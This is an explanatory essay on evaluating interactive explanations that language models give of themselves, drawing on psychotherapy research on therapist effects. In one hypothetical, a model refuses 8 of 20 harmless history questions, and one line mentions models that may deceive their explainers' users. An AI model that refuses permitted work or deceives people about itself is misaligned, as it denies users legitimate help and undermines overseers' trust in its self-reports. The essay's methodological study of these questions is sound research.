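# Separating Explainer Skill from Listener Variation in Evaluations of Interactive Model Explanations

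## Why the listener is part of an interactive explanation

An interactive explanation is a conversation in which a language model helps a person understand how a model, usually itself, behaves. Researchers evaluate these conversations by testing the person afterwards. The score depends on both the model's skill at explaining and the person's questions, which determine much of what the model explains.

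Suppose two people, Dana and Omar, each spend fifteen minutes questioning the same model about when it refuses requests. Omar asks why it refuses anything at all and gets a general account of harm and company policy. Dana asks about requests near the edge, such as a history student's question about explosives, and gets examples and their exceptions. Both then predict which of twenty new requests the model will refuse. Dana gets 17 right and Omar gets 12. They questioned the same model, so the gap cannot come from a difference in explaining skill between models. If Omar had questioned a different model, an evaluator might easily have attributed the gap to such a difference.

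The questions also affect how accurate the answers are likely to be. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) had four models predict whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then gave them the same requests in a fresh conversation. The predictions were right 80 to 96 percent of the time overall, but accuracy fell to between 56 and 79 percent for requests that a model refused on some tries and answered on others. Gondil's models made predictions and didn't explain anything to a listener, but the result suggests a trade-off for Dana, because the borderline cases she asks about are the informative ones and also the ones where the model is most often wrong about itself.

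The *explainer* is the model together with its prompt and tools. The *listener* is the person who talks to the explainer and takes the test. The *concept* is the fact or pattern the listener is meant to learn, which here is when the model refuses.

### Fixed artefacts and conversations

Older explanation methods produce a fixed output, such as a feature-importance chart, which shows how strongly each input (temperature or time of day, for example) influences a model's predictions. Everyone who opens the chart sees the same thing. Explainable AI, the field that develops these methods, has increasingly moved from such one-shot explanations to interactive ones, as *Explanation Navigator* (2026) recounts. But according to *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026), the dominant approach to evaluation still treats an explanation as an isolated stimulus, which participants rate or use to make a decision.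 That is reasonable for a chart, but in a conversation each participant receives a different explanation.

In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) compared fixed and interactive explanations. Forty-two people predicted hourly bike rentals with the help of a deliberately weakened model and charts of each feature's contribution. Some could consult a fixed page of questions and answers about the charts, while others could question a chat assistant. When tested later without help, the chat group correctly answered 50 percent of the questions about the model's workings and the fixed-page group 47 percent, a difference well within chance. Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a much larger sample would change this. That seems too confident, since their test statistic implies a standard error of about six percentage points, and a ten-point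 advantage for the chat would also fit the data. The explanation also varied within the chat group, depending on what each person asked. Participants made only modest use of the available help, and those who asked the assistant little learned little from it, so the group's average reflects both the assistant and its members' readiness to ask.

### Agentic interpretability and its evaluation problem

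Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, made the conversation itself the method. Their proposal, from Google DeepMind, has three components:

- *Proactive assistance.* The model takes the initiative: it offers clarifications that the listener did not request, or suggests what to explore next.
- *Multi-turn interaction.* Understanding builds up over an extended dialogue, with room for follow-up and correction.
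- *A mutual mental model.* The model keeps a representation, explicit or implicit, of what the listener knows and misunderstands, and uses it to choose what to explain. The listener meanwhile forms a working picture of the model.

An explainer of this kind might infer from Omar's questions that he expects a refusal whenever a weapon comes up, and offer him a counterexample without being asked. The proposal comes from a position paper that gives hypothetical examples and reports no experiment. It also assumes a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues think methods that inspect internals may be a better fit for models that may deceive.

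Kim and colleagues call this evaluation problem "human-entangled-in-the-loop" because the person's replies help generate the explanation, whereas in an ordinary human-in-the-loop study the person judges or uses a finished one. Without Omar's replies, there would be no explanation to evaluate. They expect this to make it exceptionally difficult to reproduce a result, run a controlled comparison or isolate a single variable. One reason is that even experts who attended the same school and work on the same project will each prefer a different way of understanding the material. Models add further variation, because slightly rewording a question can substantially change the meaning of the answer. Over many turns, these two sources of variation combine to produce a vast range of possible conversations, which widens as the knowledge becomes more complex.

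Human studies are also expensive, so the proposal recommends language models as stand-in listeners during development. No one can observe a listener's mental model directly, so an evaluator has to use a proxy, such as how well the listener predicts the model's behaviour on new inputs. The listener's confidence is a poor substitute for this measure. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations raised 28 participants' confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale but their accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent.

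One objection to interactive explanation is that a conversation leaves nothing for other people to inspect and agree on. Kim and colleagues reply that the model can write a summary at the end, like meeting notes. This helps, but the summaries for two listeners would differ, and each would document one conversation rather than what the explainer does for listeners in general.

Evaluators rarely need to repeat a conversation exactly, which is difficult to do. They can let conversations vary and estimate how much of the variation in scores is associated with the explainer and how much with everything else.

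### Where differences in scores come from

Five sources matter, and the refusal case has room for all of them once other models and listeners join it.

| Source | What it is | In the refusal case |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer | How much better or worse listeners do on average with one explainer than with the others | People who question this model average 15 out of 20, against 14 across all models |
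| Listener | How much better or worse one person does than others, averaged over explainers | Dana averages 16 and Omar 13, whichever models they question |
| Pairing | What remains when a particular listener and explainer do better or worse together than their separate effects predict | Omar's broad questions draw unusually vague answers from this model |
| Concept | How easy the fact or pattern is to learn | Refusals may be easier to predict than, say, when the model will search the web |
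| Chance | What would change if the same conversation and test took place again | The model words an answer differently; Omar guesses luckily |

A score is then a sum:

score = overall average + explainer effect + listener effect + pairing effect + concept effect + chance

Both people learned the same concept, so we can set its effect to zero. The model's effect is 15 − 14 = +1. Dana's is +2, which predicts 14 + 1 + 2 = 17, her actual score. Omar's is −1, which predicts 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, but he scored 12. The missing two points are some mixture of pairing and chance, and we can't separate the two with a single conversation.

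*Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (Fichtel, Spliethöver et al., 2025) gives an idea of real magnitudes, although its topics were a board game, black holes and the sleep cycle rather than models. The same language model explained one of these topics to each of 277 people, with either a short prompt or a longer one that told it to check the listener's understanding and adapt. Average comprehension was 75.1 percent with the short prompt and 74.6 percent with the long one. Within each group, scores had a standard deviation of about 16 points.

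The 16-point spread reflects more than lasting differences between people. Each person had only one conversation, so it also includes the effects of pairing and chance. The test had only 14 questions. If they were independent and equally hard, the score of a listener with a 75 percent chance of answering each correctly would have a standard deviation of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 14), or about 12 points, from luck alone. Luck would then account for about half of the variance. Fichtel and colleagues also noticed fewer middling scores and more very good and very bad ones with the longer prompt, and concluded that it helped some listeners and not others, which would be a pairing effect. But the standard deviations for the two prompts barely differ (15.6 and 16.6), and no listener tried both prompts.

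Scores differed more between topics than between prompts. With the short prompt, people answered 59.6 percent of the practical questions correctly for the board game and 76.4 percent for black holes, though some of the gap may come from each topic having its own questions.

Some differences between listeners probably last. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, followed 7,955 chatbot users through about 140,000 sessions and found that people develop a way of addressing a chatbot early and settle into it quickly. Omar would likely ask the next model broad questions too.

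*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) measures chance variation directly, using a language model as the user. Two runs of an identical set-up led to the same verdict on the assistant 79.1 percent of the time, so roughly one pair in five disagreed even though nothing had changed. When the simulated user differed, agreement averaged about 73 percent. This further drop of about six points is a poor guide to human listeners, who probably differ from one another more than simulated users do.

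### Fixed and random effects, nested and crossed designs

An analyst treats explainers as *fixed effects* when the conclusions concern only the models in the study, such as whether one model taught listeners about refusals better than another. The analyst uses *random effects* to treat the people or models in a study as a sample from a larger population. Listeners are usually random effects because the study isn't about those particular people. Concepts can be either, depending on whether the study is about a specific concept, such as refusal, or uses it to represent facts about models in general.

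In a *nested* design, each listener meets one explainer. Dana and Omar question one model while two other people question another, so comparing the models also means comparing different people. Random assignment and large groups even out listener effects, but evaluators still cannot separate them from pairing effects. In a *crossed* design, each listener meets several explainers, so evaluators can compare Dana's result with one model to her result with another. But because she will remember what she learned the first time, her second conversation needs a new concept.

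### Therapists as explainers, patients as listeners

Psychotherapy researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. They want to know how much of a patient's outcome to credit to the therapist when treatment is a conversation between the two. The therapist corresponds to the explainer and the patient to the listener.

*Orthogonal Factorial Designs for Trials of Therapist‐Delivered Interventions* (Walwyn, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes how trials have handled a related problem, the confounding of therapist with type of therapy. In one British trial, 50 therapists treated 510 patients, but counsellors delivered one therapy and cognitive behavioural therapists the other, so any difference between the therapies could be a difference between the two groups of therapists. In an earlier project, each of five therapists delivered both therapies under study, which separates the effect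 of the therapist from that of the therapy. Researchers comparing explanatory prompts can likewise separate the effects of prompt and model by running every prompt on every model.

The comparison between therapists and models is limited in several ways. The British trial had about ten patients per therapist, so each therapist's average was uncertain. One model can talk to thousands of people, so an evaluator can estimate its average about as precisely as the budget for listeners allows.

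A model can also be copied and rerun. Therapists learn on the job, so Walwyn and colleagues build time periods into their designs. An evaluator who controls the model version can start every listener with an identical explainer, and can ask it Omar's opening question a hundred times to see how much the answers vary. The evaluator cannot rerun the whole conversation this way, because Omar's next question may not fit a changed answer, and Omar cannot forget what he has already learned.

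Evaluators have too few explainers. Statisticians usually treat therapists as random effects, assuming that those in a trial are a sample from a population of interest. Studies of models tend to include only a handful, and it is unclear what population they would represent. Two of the four models in Gondil's study came from the same company. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), a set of memory experiments on six models, the identity of the model accounted for 36 percent of the variance in one outcome and 49 percent in another. The paper treats these figures as indicative only and limits its main conclusions to the six models tested.

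The last difference, that the listener's questions steer what the explainer says, is partly one of degree, because patients steer therapy too. In *Responsiveness in Psychotherapy*, Stiles, Honos-Webb and Surko describe therapist and client as influencing each other on every time scale, and warn that research that assumes simple linear relations may therefore be untrustworthy. But a listener, unlike a patient, is tested on subjects that never came up.

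Studies of human explainers indicate how far a listener can steer an explanation. In *Adaptive Explanations*, Fisher (2025) recorded volunteers explaining a board game. The explainers covered 49 percent of the possible topics with listeners who were free to take part, and 37 percent with trained listeners who gave only neutral signals such as "mhm". The drop is large for a change in the listener, although the figures come from separate studies with different explainers, and coverage is not the same as understanding.

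When models are compared, steering can even reverse their ranking. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example in which 100 people ask each of two models for help with a routine email. Both models produce a usable draft for 90 percent of routine emails, but for difficult emails the stronger model succeeds 70 percent of the time and the weaker one 30 percent. Users who receive an excellent draft return with a difficult email, those who receive a draft that is only usable return with another routine one, and the rest leave. Because the stronger model writes more excellent drafts, it gets 80 difficult requests and 10 routine ones in the second round, while the weaker model gets 10 difficult and 80 routine. Averaged over the two rounds, the weaker model's success rate is 86.7 percent and the stronger model's is 81.1 percent. Li distinguishes the common-distribution effect, which compares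 models on identical requests, from the induced-distribution effect, which compares them on the requests each attracts.

Giving every listener the same test afterwards avoids scoring explainers on questions of unequal difficulty, but the conversations still differ. A good explainer may lead a listener to harder and harder requests, leaving little time for the easy ones that make up most of the test.

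## Choosing what a listener must be able to do afterwards

An evaluator who gives every listener the same test still has to decide what it should measure. "The model explains itself well" could mean that listeners leave the conversation satisfied or that they can predict what the model will do next. An explainer can satisfy listeners without making them able to predict what the model will do.

### A claim that results could contradict

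A testable version of the claim names the explainer, the alternative, the listeners, the concepts and the outcome. For the refusal case it might look like this:

| Part | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer | One version of the model, with a prompt that tells it to offer borderline examples | Another version or prompt may explain better or worse |
| Alternative | The same version with its ordinary prompt | "Well" means little without a comparison |
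| Listeners | Adults who use a chatbot every week and have no training in machine learning | Engineers may ask more revealing questions |
| Concepts | When the model refuses, and when it searches the web | Skill at explaining refusals may not carry over to other behaviour |
| Outcome | Correct predictions on 20 new inputs per concept, without the model's help | Satisfaction, or accuracy with help, could favour a different explainer |

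The claim is then that such adults predict the model's refusals and searches more accurately after fifteen minutes with the first prompt than after fifteen minutes with the second.

An evaluation should also state how large a difference would matter. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people a series of curves and asked them to predict how a simulated AI would classify each one. Highlighting marked the part of the curve that determined the classification, more accurately for some groups than for others. They treated a drop of ten percentage points, or two more errors in twenty predictions, as the smallest that mattered. When the highlighting was 85 percent correct, participants' accuracy was 6.6 points lower than with perfect highlighting, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher. Because that interval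 included both no drop and a drop of ten points, Baer and colleagues called the comparison inconclusive. Without a stated margin, they might easily have reported it as "no difference".

### Scoring a listener's predictions

*Simulatability* is how well a person can predict what a model will do on new inputs. Kim and colleagues give it a formal version. Let x be an input to the model and y its output. A concept function f assigns each pair a value, c = f(x, y). For refusals, f(x, y) is 1 if y is a refusal and 0 if it is an answer. The listener sees a new input and guesses the value, and the evaluator compares the guess, ĉ, with the true c. Over n new inputs,

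accuracy = (number of inputs for which ĉ = f(x, y)) / n

Dana predicted 17 of 20 cases correctly, so her accuracy is 0.85. For some concepts, the listener also needs to see the output, for example to predict whether the model would rate a given answer as good. If no one can query f, Kim and colleagues instead use performance on a task that uses the knowledge, such as a chess player's rating after lessons from a chess model.

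An accuracy score needs a baseline. If the model refuses only 6 of the 20 requests, someone who always predicts that it will answer gets 14 right, two more than Omar did. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by using equal numbers of both classes, so that guessing would score 50 percent.

The listener's expected score also has a ceiling, because models do not always respond to the same request in the same way. Suppose the model responds consistently to 15 of the requests and refuses each of the other five on 60 percent of tries. A listener who knows this will predict a refusal for all five and be right about three on average, for an expected score of 18 out of 20. The evaluator can raise the ceiling by running each request many times and counting the more common response as correct.

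Right-or-wrong scoring also treats a near miss like a serious error. In *Loss in Value*, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues had 69 people predict the moves of an AI that played an expanded version of tic-tac-toe. They scored each prediction by the difference between the AI's rating of the move it made and its rating of the move the participant expected. With this score, there was a visible difference between two versions of the explanations on six of 17 predictions, compared with one under right-or-wrong scoring. On three of those six, the newer explanations made predictions worse, because participants relied on a list of the AI's top five moves after the game had changed course. The researchers identified the six differences by looking at plots, so some may be due to chance.

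An evaluator could grade predictions about refusals similarly, with a penalty equal to the frequency of the more common response minus that of the predicted one. A listener who predicts that the model will answer would lose 0.10 if the model refuses on 55 percent of tries, and 0.90 if it refuses on 95 percent.

Prediction tests only part of understanding. In Baer and colleagues' study, 23 people who saw perfect highlighting predicted at least 80 percent of the classifications, but only 12 of them could name the AI's rule. The others may have learned to use the highlighting without grasping the rule, or may have struggled to put a visual pattern into words. Evaluators can usefully ask listeners to state the rule as well, but that question is a poor replacement for the prediction test.

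### Learning about a model and improving it

Kim and colleagues distinguish two goals for these conversations. In *case learn*, the listener wants to understand a concept that the model defines, such as when it refuses, and prediction is the natural test. In *case improve*, the listener wants the model to behave better. The evaluator compares the original model M with the changed model M′ by checking whether f(x, M′(x)) is more favourable on average than f(x, M(x)). Here f represents what people want, such as a correct answer, rather than the concept being learned.

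Kim and colleagues regard knowing how to improve a system as concrete evidence of understanding, but they also object that this test may only measure model improvement, which other methods might achieve just as well. The objection is strong because the explainer can supply the improvement itself. Suppose a model refuses 8 of 20 harmless history questions, and Omar complains to it about these refusals. The model drafts a sentence for its own system prompt, Omar pastes it in, and the model now refuses only 2 of the 20. Omar may still not know why the sentence worked or which two questions the model still refuses. What he learned about the model before the change may even mislead him about how it behaves now.

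Understanding can also come without improvement. Dana may predict refusals very well and have no means of changing them.

To use improvement as evidence of understanding, an evaluator could show listeners several untested changes to the prompt and ask them to predict which will work. A listener who only passed on the model's suggestions should predict no better than someone who never spoke to the model.

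### Safeguards against undeserved credit

Listeners can do well on a prediction test for reasons other than a good explanation. Dana may have been able to predict 16 of the 20 refusals before the conversation, in which case the model taught her very little. A pre-test measures how many she could already predict. This is especially important when each model explains itself, because the correct answers then differ between explainers, and a model whose refusals follow common sense will produce high scores even if it explains nothing. However, listeners also learn from a pre-test what to ask about. The evaluator can skip it for a random half of the listeners and check whether they do as well at the end as those who took it.

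New test items prevent listeners from succeeding by memory. Dana heard how the model handles a history student's question about explosives, so she could answer that question without grasping the general pattern. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, taught 189 people to choose the best age to claim US Social Security benefits. Participants practised on ten scenarios, with some participants receiving an explanation after each one, and then faced ten new scenarios.

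The researchers also withdrew the explanations for the test, along with a box of definitions. A listener who still has access to the explainer can ask it for the answer, and the score then partly measures the explainer's ability to answer test questions. *Explanation Navigator* took the same precaution with 316 people who learned to read charts of an AI's credit-limit scores. Those with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two applicants. The chatbot was then removed, and everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants using only the charts. Evaluators can allow help during the test if their claim is about assisted use, but they then have to state that.

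A delayed test, perhaps a week later, distinguishes lasting knowledge from what the listener merely remembers right after the conversation. Explainers could easily rank differently on immediate and delayed tests, since a crisp summary may help most after five minutes, while examples the listener had to work through may help more after a week. Shymanski and colleagues and Baer and colleagues tested people in the same session in which they learned, so their results don't show how much people retained. A delayed test needs another set of new items, the same version of the model, and a record of how much each listener used the model in the meantime and who failed to return.

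The last safeguard is to include items on which general knowledge gives the wrong answer. Most people would guess that a model refuses to help build a bomb, so a correct prediction there is not evidence that the explanation helped. A request to "kill" a frozen computer program is more informative if the model is oversensitive to the word and refuses. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, note that no one can tell whether people understood an algorithm that matches their beliefs, and that those beliefs can distort what people learn about an algorithm that contradicts them. They therefore labelled their data with the letters A to F and gave it no real-world meaning. Baer and colleagues' artificial curves serve the same purpose.

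Evaluators of a chatbot's refusals cannot remove the meaning from the requests, but they can ask people who have never questioned the model to predict which candidate requests it will refuse, and see which ones most people get wrong. The test should mix these with ordinary requests. Otherwise, a listener could do well by always predicting the opposite of what seems sensible.

*Explanation Navigator* also includes questions that the explanation cannot answer. For six of its ten questions, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". People who had only the charts recognised this 28.7 percent of the time for one type of chart and 16.4 percent for the other. Those who had used the full chatbot, which pointed out what a chart could not show and then offered one that could, did so 65.7 and 60.6 percent of the time. They also did better on the questions that the charts did answer,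 by about 13 points for each type, which suggests that the chatbot did more than make people readier to choose "cannot tell".

### A test of written self-explanations

Hong and Roth, in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, measured confidence and accuracy. Their 28 volunteers were students, from bachelor's to doctoral level, and most used language models heavily. Each volunteer saw a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, together with GPT-4's answer. The volunteers then predicted GPT-4's answer to a variation of the question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In a second phase, they also saw an explanation that GPT-4 had written. The researchers built the test from 50 starting questions with seven variations each.

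Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, about two-thirds of the remaining distance to the top of the scale, while accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634, about a twentieth of the remaining distance to 1.

| How the question was varied | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Rewritten by Llama 3.3 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
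| Premise reversed | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Supporting fact added | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Key term replaced | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Quantity word changed | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Each row is based on 100 questions. If the predictions were independent, the standard error of a change would be about six points within a row and two to three points overall, so even the largest gain could be chance. The differences between rows are much larger. Participants already did well when the variation was small, because they could assume that GPT-4 would repeat its answer. For the reversed premises, Hong and Roth had GPT-4 write variations that would change the answer, and participants did worse than a coin toss on these in both phases. An explanation could have helped most on these items, but some participants commented that it did not cover the condition that had changed.

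The rise in confidence could have other causes. Explanations always came in the second phase, after practice, and no group went through that phase without them. The explanation also stayed on screen. The participants' instructions describe it as covering the new question, which would have given the answer away, but the main text describes it as covering the original one. The main text is much more likely to be right, because accuracy was low. A language model that took the same test gained far more from the explanations than people did.

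This was not a test of interactive explanation, since no one could ask GPT-4 about the changed condition.

### Dialogue against a written report

An earlier experiment let people choose their questions and used several of the safeguards above. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, asked people to predict whether a model would classify a person as earning more than $50,000 a year. It had three phases:

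- *Initial test.* Participants predicted the model's classifications from intuition alone.
- *Learning.* They saw the model's classifications of similar people. One group clicked on ready-made questions and read the answers in a chat window, and the other received all the answers at once in a report. After each case, both groups predicted the classification of a slightly altered one.
- *Final test.* They classified the people from the initial test again, without explanations.

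The groups did about equally well at first, and the dialogue group did better at the end (p = 0.004). The p-value appears to be one-sided, and a two-sided test would give roughly 0.008. The published test statistic implies that a randomly chosen member of the dialogue group outscored one from the report group about 65 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they felt they understood the model, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the advantage.

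Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people but analysed only 107. They excluded people who failed attention checks or rushed, and anyone who justified a final prediction with "work-life balance", an irrelevant attribute they had planted. The explanations could affect whether people made that mistake, so this last exclusion may have removed different kinds of people from the two groups.

The final test also reused the cases from the initial one, and the learning phase had used close variants of them, so some participants may have remembered a similar case without learning how the model works. The researchers used close variants because, in a trial run with 80 students, they had chosen practice questions at random, and the students could not apply what they had just learned to cases so different from the examples. An evaluator can include both cases that resemble the learning examples and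 cases that don't, and report the results separately.

The pre-test can also make comparisons more precise. In the report group, pre-test and final scores correlated at 0.43, so pre-test scores accounted for 18 percent (0.43²) of the variance in final scores. Adjusting for a pre-test with that correlation improves precision about as much as adding 23 percent more listeners.

Later experiments have given mixed support for dialogue. *SimXAI* (2026) replaced the conversational part of TalkToModel, a system that answers questions about a model's predictions. Across 30 sessions, people using the new version answered more questions correctly and rated it higher. The bike-rental experiment by Kruschel and colleagues found no clear advantage for a chat assistant over a fixed page. Fichtel and colleagues tested what people understood about a topic separately from what they could do with it.

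Kölmel and colleagues suspect that interactive versions often do better because they offer more information. They gave 64 students example-based explanations of a classifier with fixed settings, random settings or settings that the students controlled, and kept the available information equivalent. Average test scores were almost the same, between 7.4 and 7.7 out of 10. Extra information does not explain Mindlin and colleagues' result, because their report contained every answer and their dialogue showed only the answers that people asked for. Choosing questions may have made people think harder, or the full report may have overwhelmed them.

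### When satisfaction picks the wrong explainer

Evaluators can't simply correct for people overrating explanations, because the amount varies. Shymanski and colleagues gave one group informative explanations and another group empty ones, which only restated what participants already knew. The two groups were equally satisfied, but the informative explanations led to significantly smaller errors on the test, and the empty ones were no better than no explanation. In Kölmel and colleagues' experiment, students with fixed settings felt they understood more than those who controlled the settings (4.27 against 3.05 on a seven-point scale), although their test scores were about equal. The full chatbot in *Explanation Navigator* raised overall accuracy by 27 to 32 points without significantly changing how easy people found the charts to understand.

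A made-up example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Forty listeners question explainer A about its refusals, and forty others question explainer B. A gives a fluent account of its principles, while B quizzes listeners on difficult cases and corrects their answers. The listeners are then tested on ten ordinary requests and ten on which common sense suggests the wrong answer. Both explainers run on the same model, so the correct answers are the same for both groups.

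| Average | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 7 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| Pre-test: ordinary + misleading requests | 9.0 + 3.0 = 12.0 | 9.0 + 3.0 = 12.0 |
| Final test: ordinary + misleading requests | 9.4 + 3.2 = 12.6 | 8.8 + 6.6 = 15.4 |
| Gain | 0.6 | 3.4 |

A leads on satisfaction by 0.9 points, and B leads on prediction by 2.8 correct answers. If individual gains have a standard deviation of 3, the standard error of the difference in gains is 3 × √(2/40), or about 0.67, so B's lead is more than four standard errors. If satisfaction has a standard deviation of 1.2, A's lead is more than three standard errors, so neither lead is likely to be due to chance. B's listeners may be less satisfied because the quiz showed them their mistakes. A test made up only of ordinary requests would also have favoured A, by 9.4 to 8.8.

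Even if more satisfied listeners to the same explainer predict better, that doesn't justify using satisfaction to compare explainers. Baer and colleagues found weak to moderate correlations between satisfaction and prediction, from 0.28 to 0.43, among people who saw perfect highlighting, though mostly none in the other groups. Suppose that, among listeners to the same explainer, each extra point of satisfaction goes with half a correct answer more. From A's lead in satisfaction, an evaluator would then expect A's listeners to get 0.45 more answers right, but they get 2.8 fewer.

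## How much psychotherapy results depend on the therapist

Even with a good test, an evaluator has to estimate how much of the variation in listeners' scores lies between explainers. Psychotherapy researchers have many estimates of the share of variation in patients' outcomes that lies between therapists, which they call the *therapist effect*. Their estimates average about 5 percent. That is enough to make one treatment look better than another when the two are equally good, and it could do the same in a comparison of explanation methods.

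### What a 5 percent effect means

Some therapists' patients do better on average than others', so part of the variance in outcomes lies between therapists. The rest lies between patients of the same therapist. The therapist effect is the between-therapist share:

therapist effect = therapist variance / (therapist variance + patient variance)

This ratio is an *intraclass correlation*, which equals the correlation between the outcomes of two patients who share a therapist. *A systematic review of therapist effects* (Johns, Barkham and colleagues, 2019) expresses it as a percentage, so a ratio of 0.05 is a therapist effect of 5 percent. "Patient variance" also includes chance and the effects of particular patient-therapist pairings, so the name is imprecise.

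Saxon, Firth and Barkham (2016), in *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors*, analysed the records of 4,034 patients with symptoms of depression and the 61 therapists who treated them in a British city. The outcome was how far a patient's score on a 27-point depression questionnaire fell between the first and last session. After adjustment for differences between caseloads, the therapist variance was 2.117 and the patient variance was 34.641, so the therapist effect was 2.117 / 36.758, or 5.8 percent of the total variance.

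The square root of the therapists' share of the variance gives their effect in standard deviations. For Saxon and colleagues' patients, √0.058 is 0.24, so patients whose therapist was one standard deviation better than average improved by an extra 0.24 standard deviations, or about 1.5 points on the questionnaire. With a share of exactly 5 percent, the figure is √0.05, or 0.22. If explainers had an effect of that size and scores on the 20-question refusal test had a standard deviation of 3, an explainer one standard deviation better than average would add about two-thirds of a correct answer.

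Patients of a therapist one standard deviation above average have outcomes that are, on average, 0.45 standard deviations better than those of patients whose therapist is one standard deviation below average. A randomly chosen patient of the better therapist would therefore do better than a randomly chosen patient of the worse one about 63 percent of the time.

The percentage of outcome variance attributed to therapists depends on the patients as well as the therapists. Wampold and Brown, in *Estimating Variability in Outcomes Attributable to Therapists*, point out that therapists in ordinary practice might differ more than those in clinical trials, but that their patients also differ more, which increases the total variance. Suppose the therapist variance is 5 and the patient variance 95. If the same therapists treat patients with twice the variance, the therapist effect falls from 5 percent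 to 5 / 195, or 2.6 percent. In the same way, an evaluator who recruits only engineers could report a larger explainer effect than one who recruits the general public, even if both test the same models. Evaluators can avoid this confusion by reporting the spread between explainers in test points as well as in percent.

### Estimates from reviews and trials

The first summary figure came from a 1991 meta-analysis by Crits-Christoph and colleagues. Across 27 treatment groups, therapists accounted for an average of 8.6 percent of the variance in outcomes, and estimates for single studies ranged from 0 to 48 percent. In 2013, Baldwin and Imel reviewed 46 studies that treated therapists as a sample from a larger population. The estimates averaged 5 percent and ranged from 0 to 55 percent. Johns and colleagues, who describe both reviews, then collected 20 studies from 2012 to 2016, with estimates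 that ranged from 0.2 to 29 percent and again averaged about 5 percent.

Much of that range is probably noise. Half of the studies in Baldwin and Imel's review had nine therapists or fewer. In Johns and colleagues' review, therapist effects tended to be smaller in studies with more therapists (a correlation of −0.67). The 29 percent figure came from a trial of a motivational therapy for pregnant women who used drugs, and the effect disappeared when the researchers left out one of the ten therapists.

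Small studies can overestimate therapist effects for several reasons. Their estimates can be far too high but cannot fall below zero. Johns and colleagues also saw signs that large effects from small samples were more likely to be published. Some older studies reported how much of the variance in their own sample the therapists' averages explained, a figure that Wampold and Brown warn is too high. If ten equally good therapists treat ten patients each, luck alone will make their averages differ, and those differences will account for about 9 percent of the variance in a typical sample. A comparison of ten explainers with ten listeners each would have the same problem.

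Wampold and Brown studied a much larger sample of 581 therapists and 6,146 patients from an American managed-care company. They put the effect at about 5 percent after adjusting for patients' initial severity. The company didn't assign patients to therapists at random, so some of the effect may reflect differences between caseloads that the adjustment missed.

One might expect smaller effects in clinical trials than in routine care, because researchers select, train and supervise the therapists in trials. Baldwin and Imel found this pattern, with an average of 3 percent in trials and 7 percent in routine care. Johns and colleagues found the reverse, with between 8 and 17 percent in trials, depending on the weighting, and about 5 percent in routine care. However, their review included only three trials, one of which involved just three nurses.

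A Dutch trial offers a closer look at whether standard procedures reduce differences between therapists. Mehta, Constantino and colleagues (2024), in *Differential between-therapist effects in more versus less standardized therapies for depression*, analysed 254 of its patients. Twenty-four therapists delivered a cognitive behavioural therapy with a detailed plan for each session. Another 35 delivered a psychodynamic therapy, which explores the relationship patterns behind a patient's depression and left them to apply general principles flexibly. The overall therapist effect was between 3 and 8 percent, depending on the outcome measure, but it was larger in the flexible therapy:

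| Outcome | Effect in structured therapy | Effect in flexible therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Depression, rated by clinicians | 2% | 16% |
| Depression, rated by patients | 6% | 16% |
| General distress, rated by patients | 4% | 10% |

Only the gap for clinicians' ratings was statistically significant, at 14 percentage points with a 95 percent interval from 3 to 29. Therapists averaged just over four patients each, so all six estimates are rough. Mehta and colleagues call each estimate significant because its interval excludes zero, but intervals of this kind nearly always do, because a variance cannot be negative. The two groups of therapists differed in profession as well as method. About two-thirds of those who delivered the flexible therapy were psychiatrists or psychiatry residents, while all those who delivered the structured one were psychologists.

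The results fit the idea that a detailed script narrows differences between therapists, but they fall well short of establishing it. A test with models would be cleaner because the same models could be used in both conditions. An evaluator could have several models follow a detailed script when explaining themselves to half of their listeners and work without one for the other half.

Treatment protocols may not narrow the differences between therapists much. In *An examination of therapists' professional characteristics as moderators*, Delgadillo, Nissen-Lie and colleagues (2024) studied 1,835 patients treated by 67 therapists in an English trial. They attributed 9.6 to 10.8 percent of the variance in outcomes to the therapists, although all of the therapists followed treatment protocols under regular supervision. None of the professional characteristics measured, such as burnout or coping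 style, predicted outcomes by itself, whereas several earlier studies had linked therapists' interpersonal skills to better results.

The clearest near-null result comes from brief treatments. *Heterogeneity in Patient-Reported Outcomes following Low-Intensity Mental Health Interventions* (Ali, Littlewood and colleagues, 2014) studied 38 therapists who gave 1,376 patients short treatments, such as guided self-help, for mild to moderate anxiety or depression. Estimates of the therapist effect ranged from 0 to 1.3 percent. The therapists had all completed the same type of one-year qualification. Each patient went to the first available therapist, so differences in caseload were unlikely to inflate the estimates.

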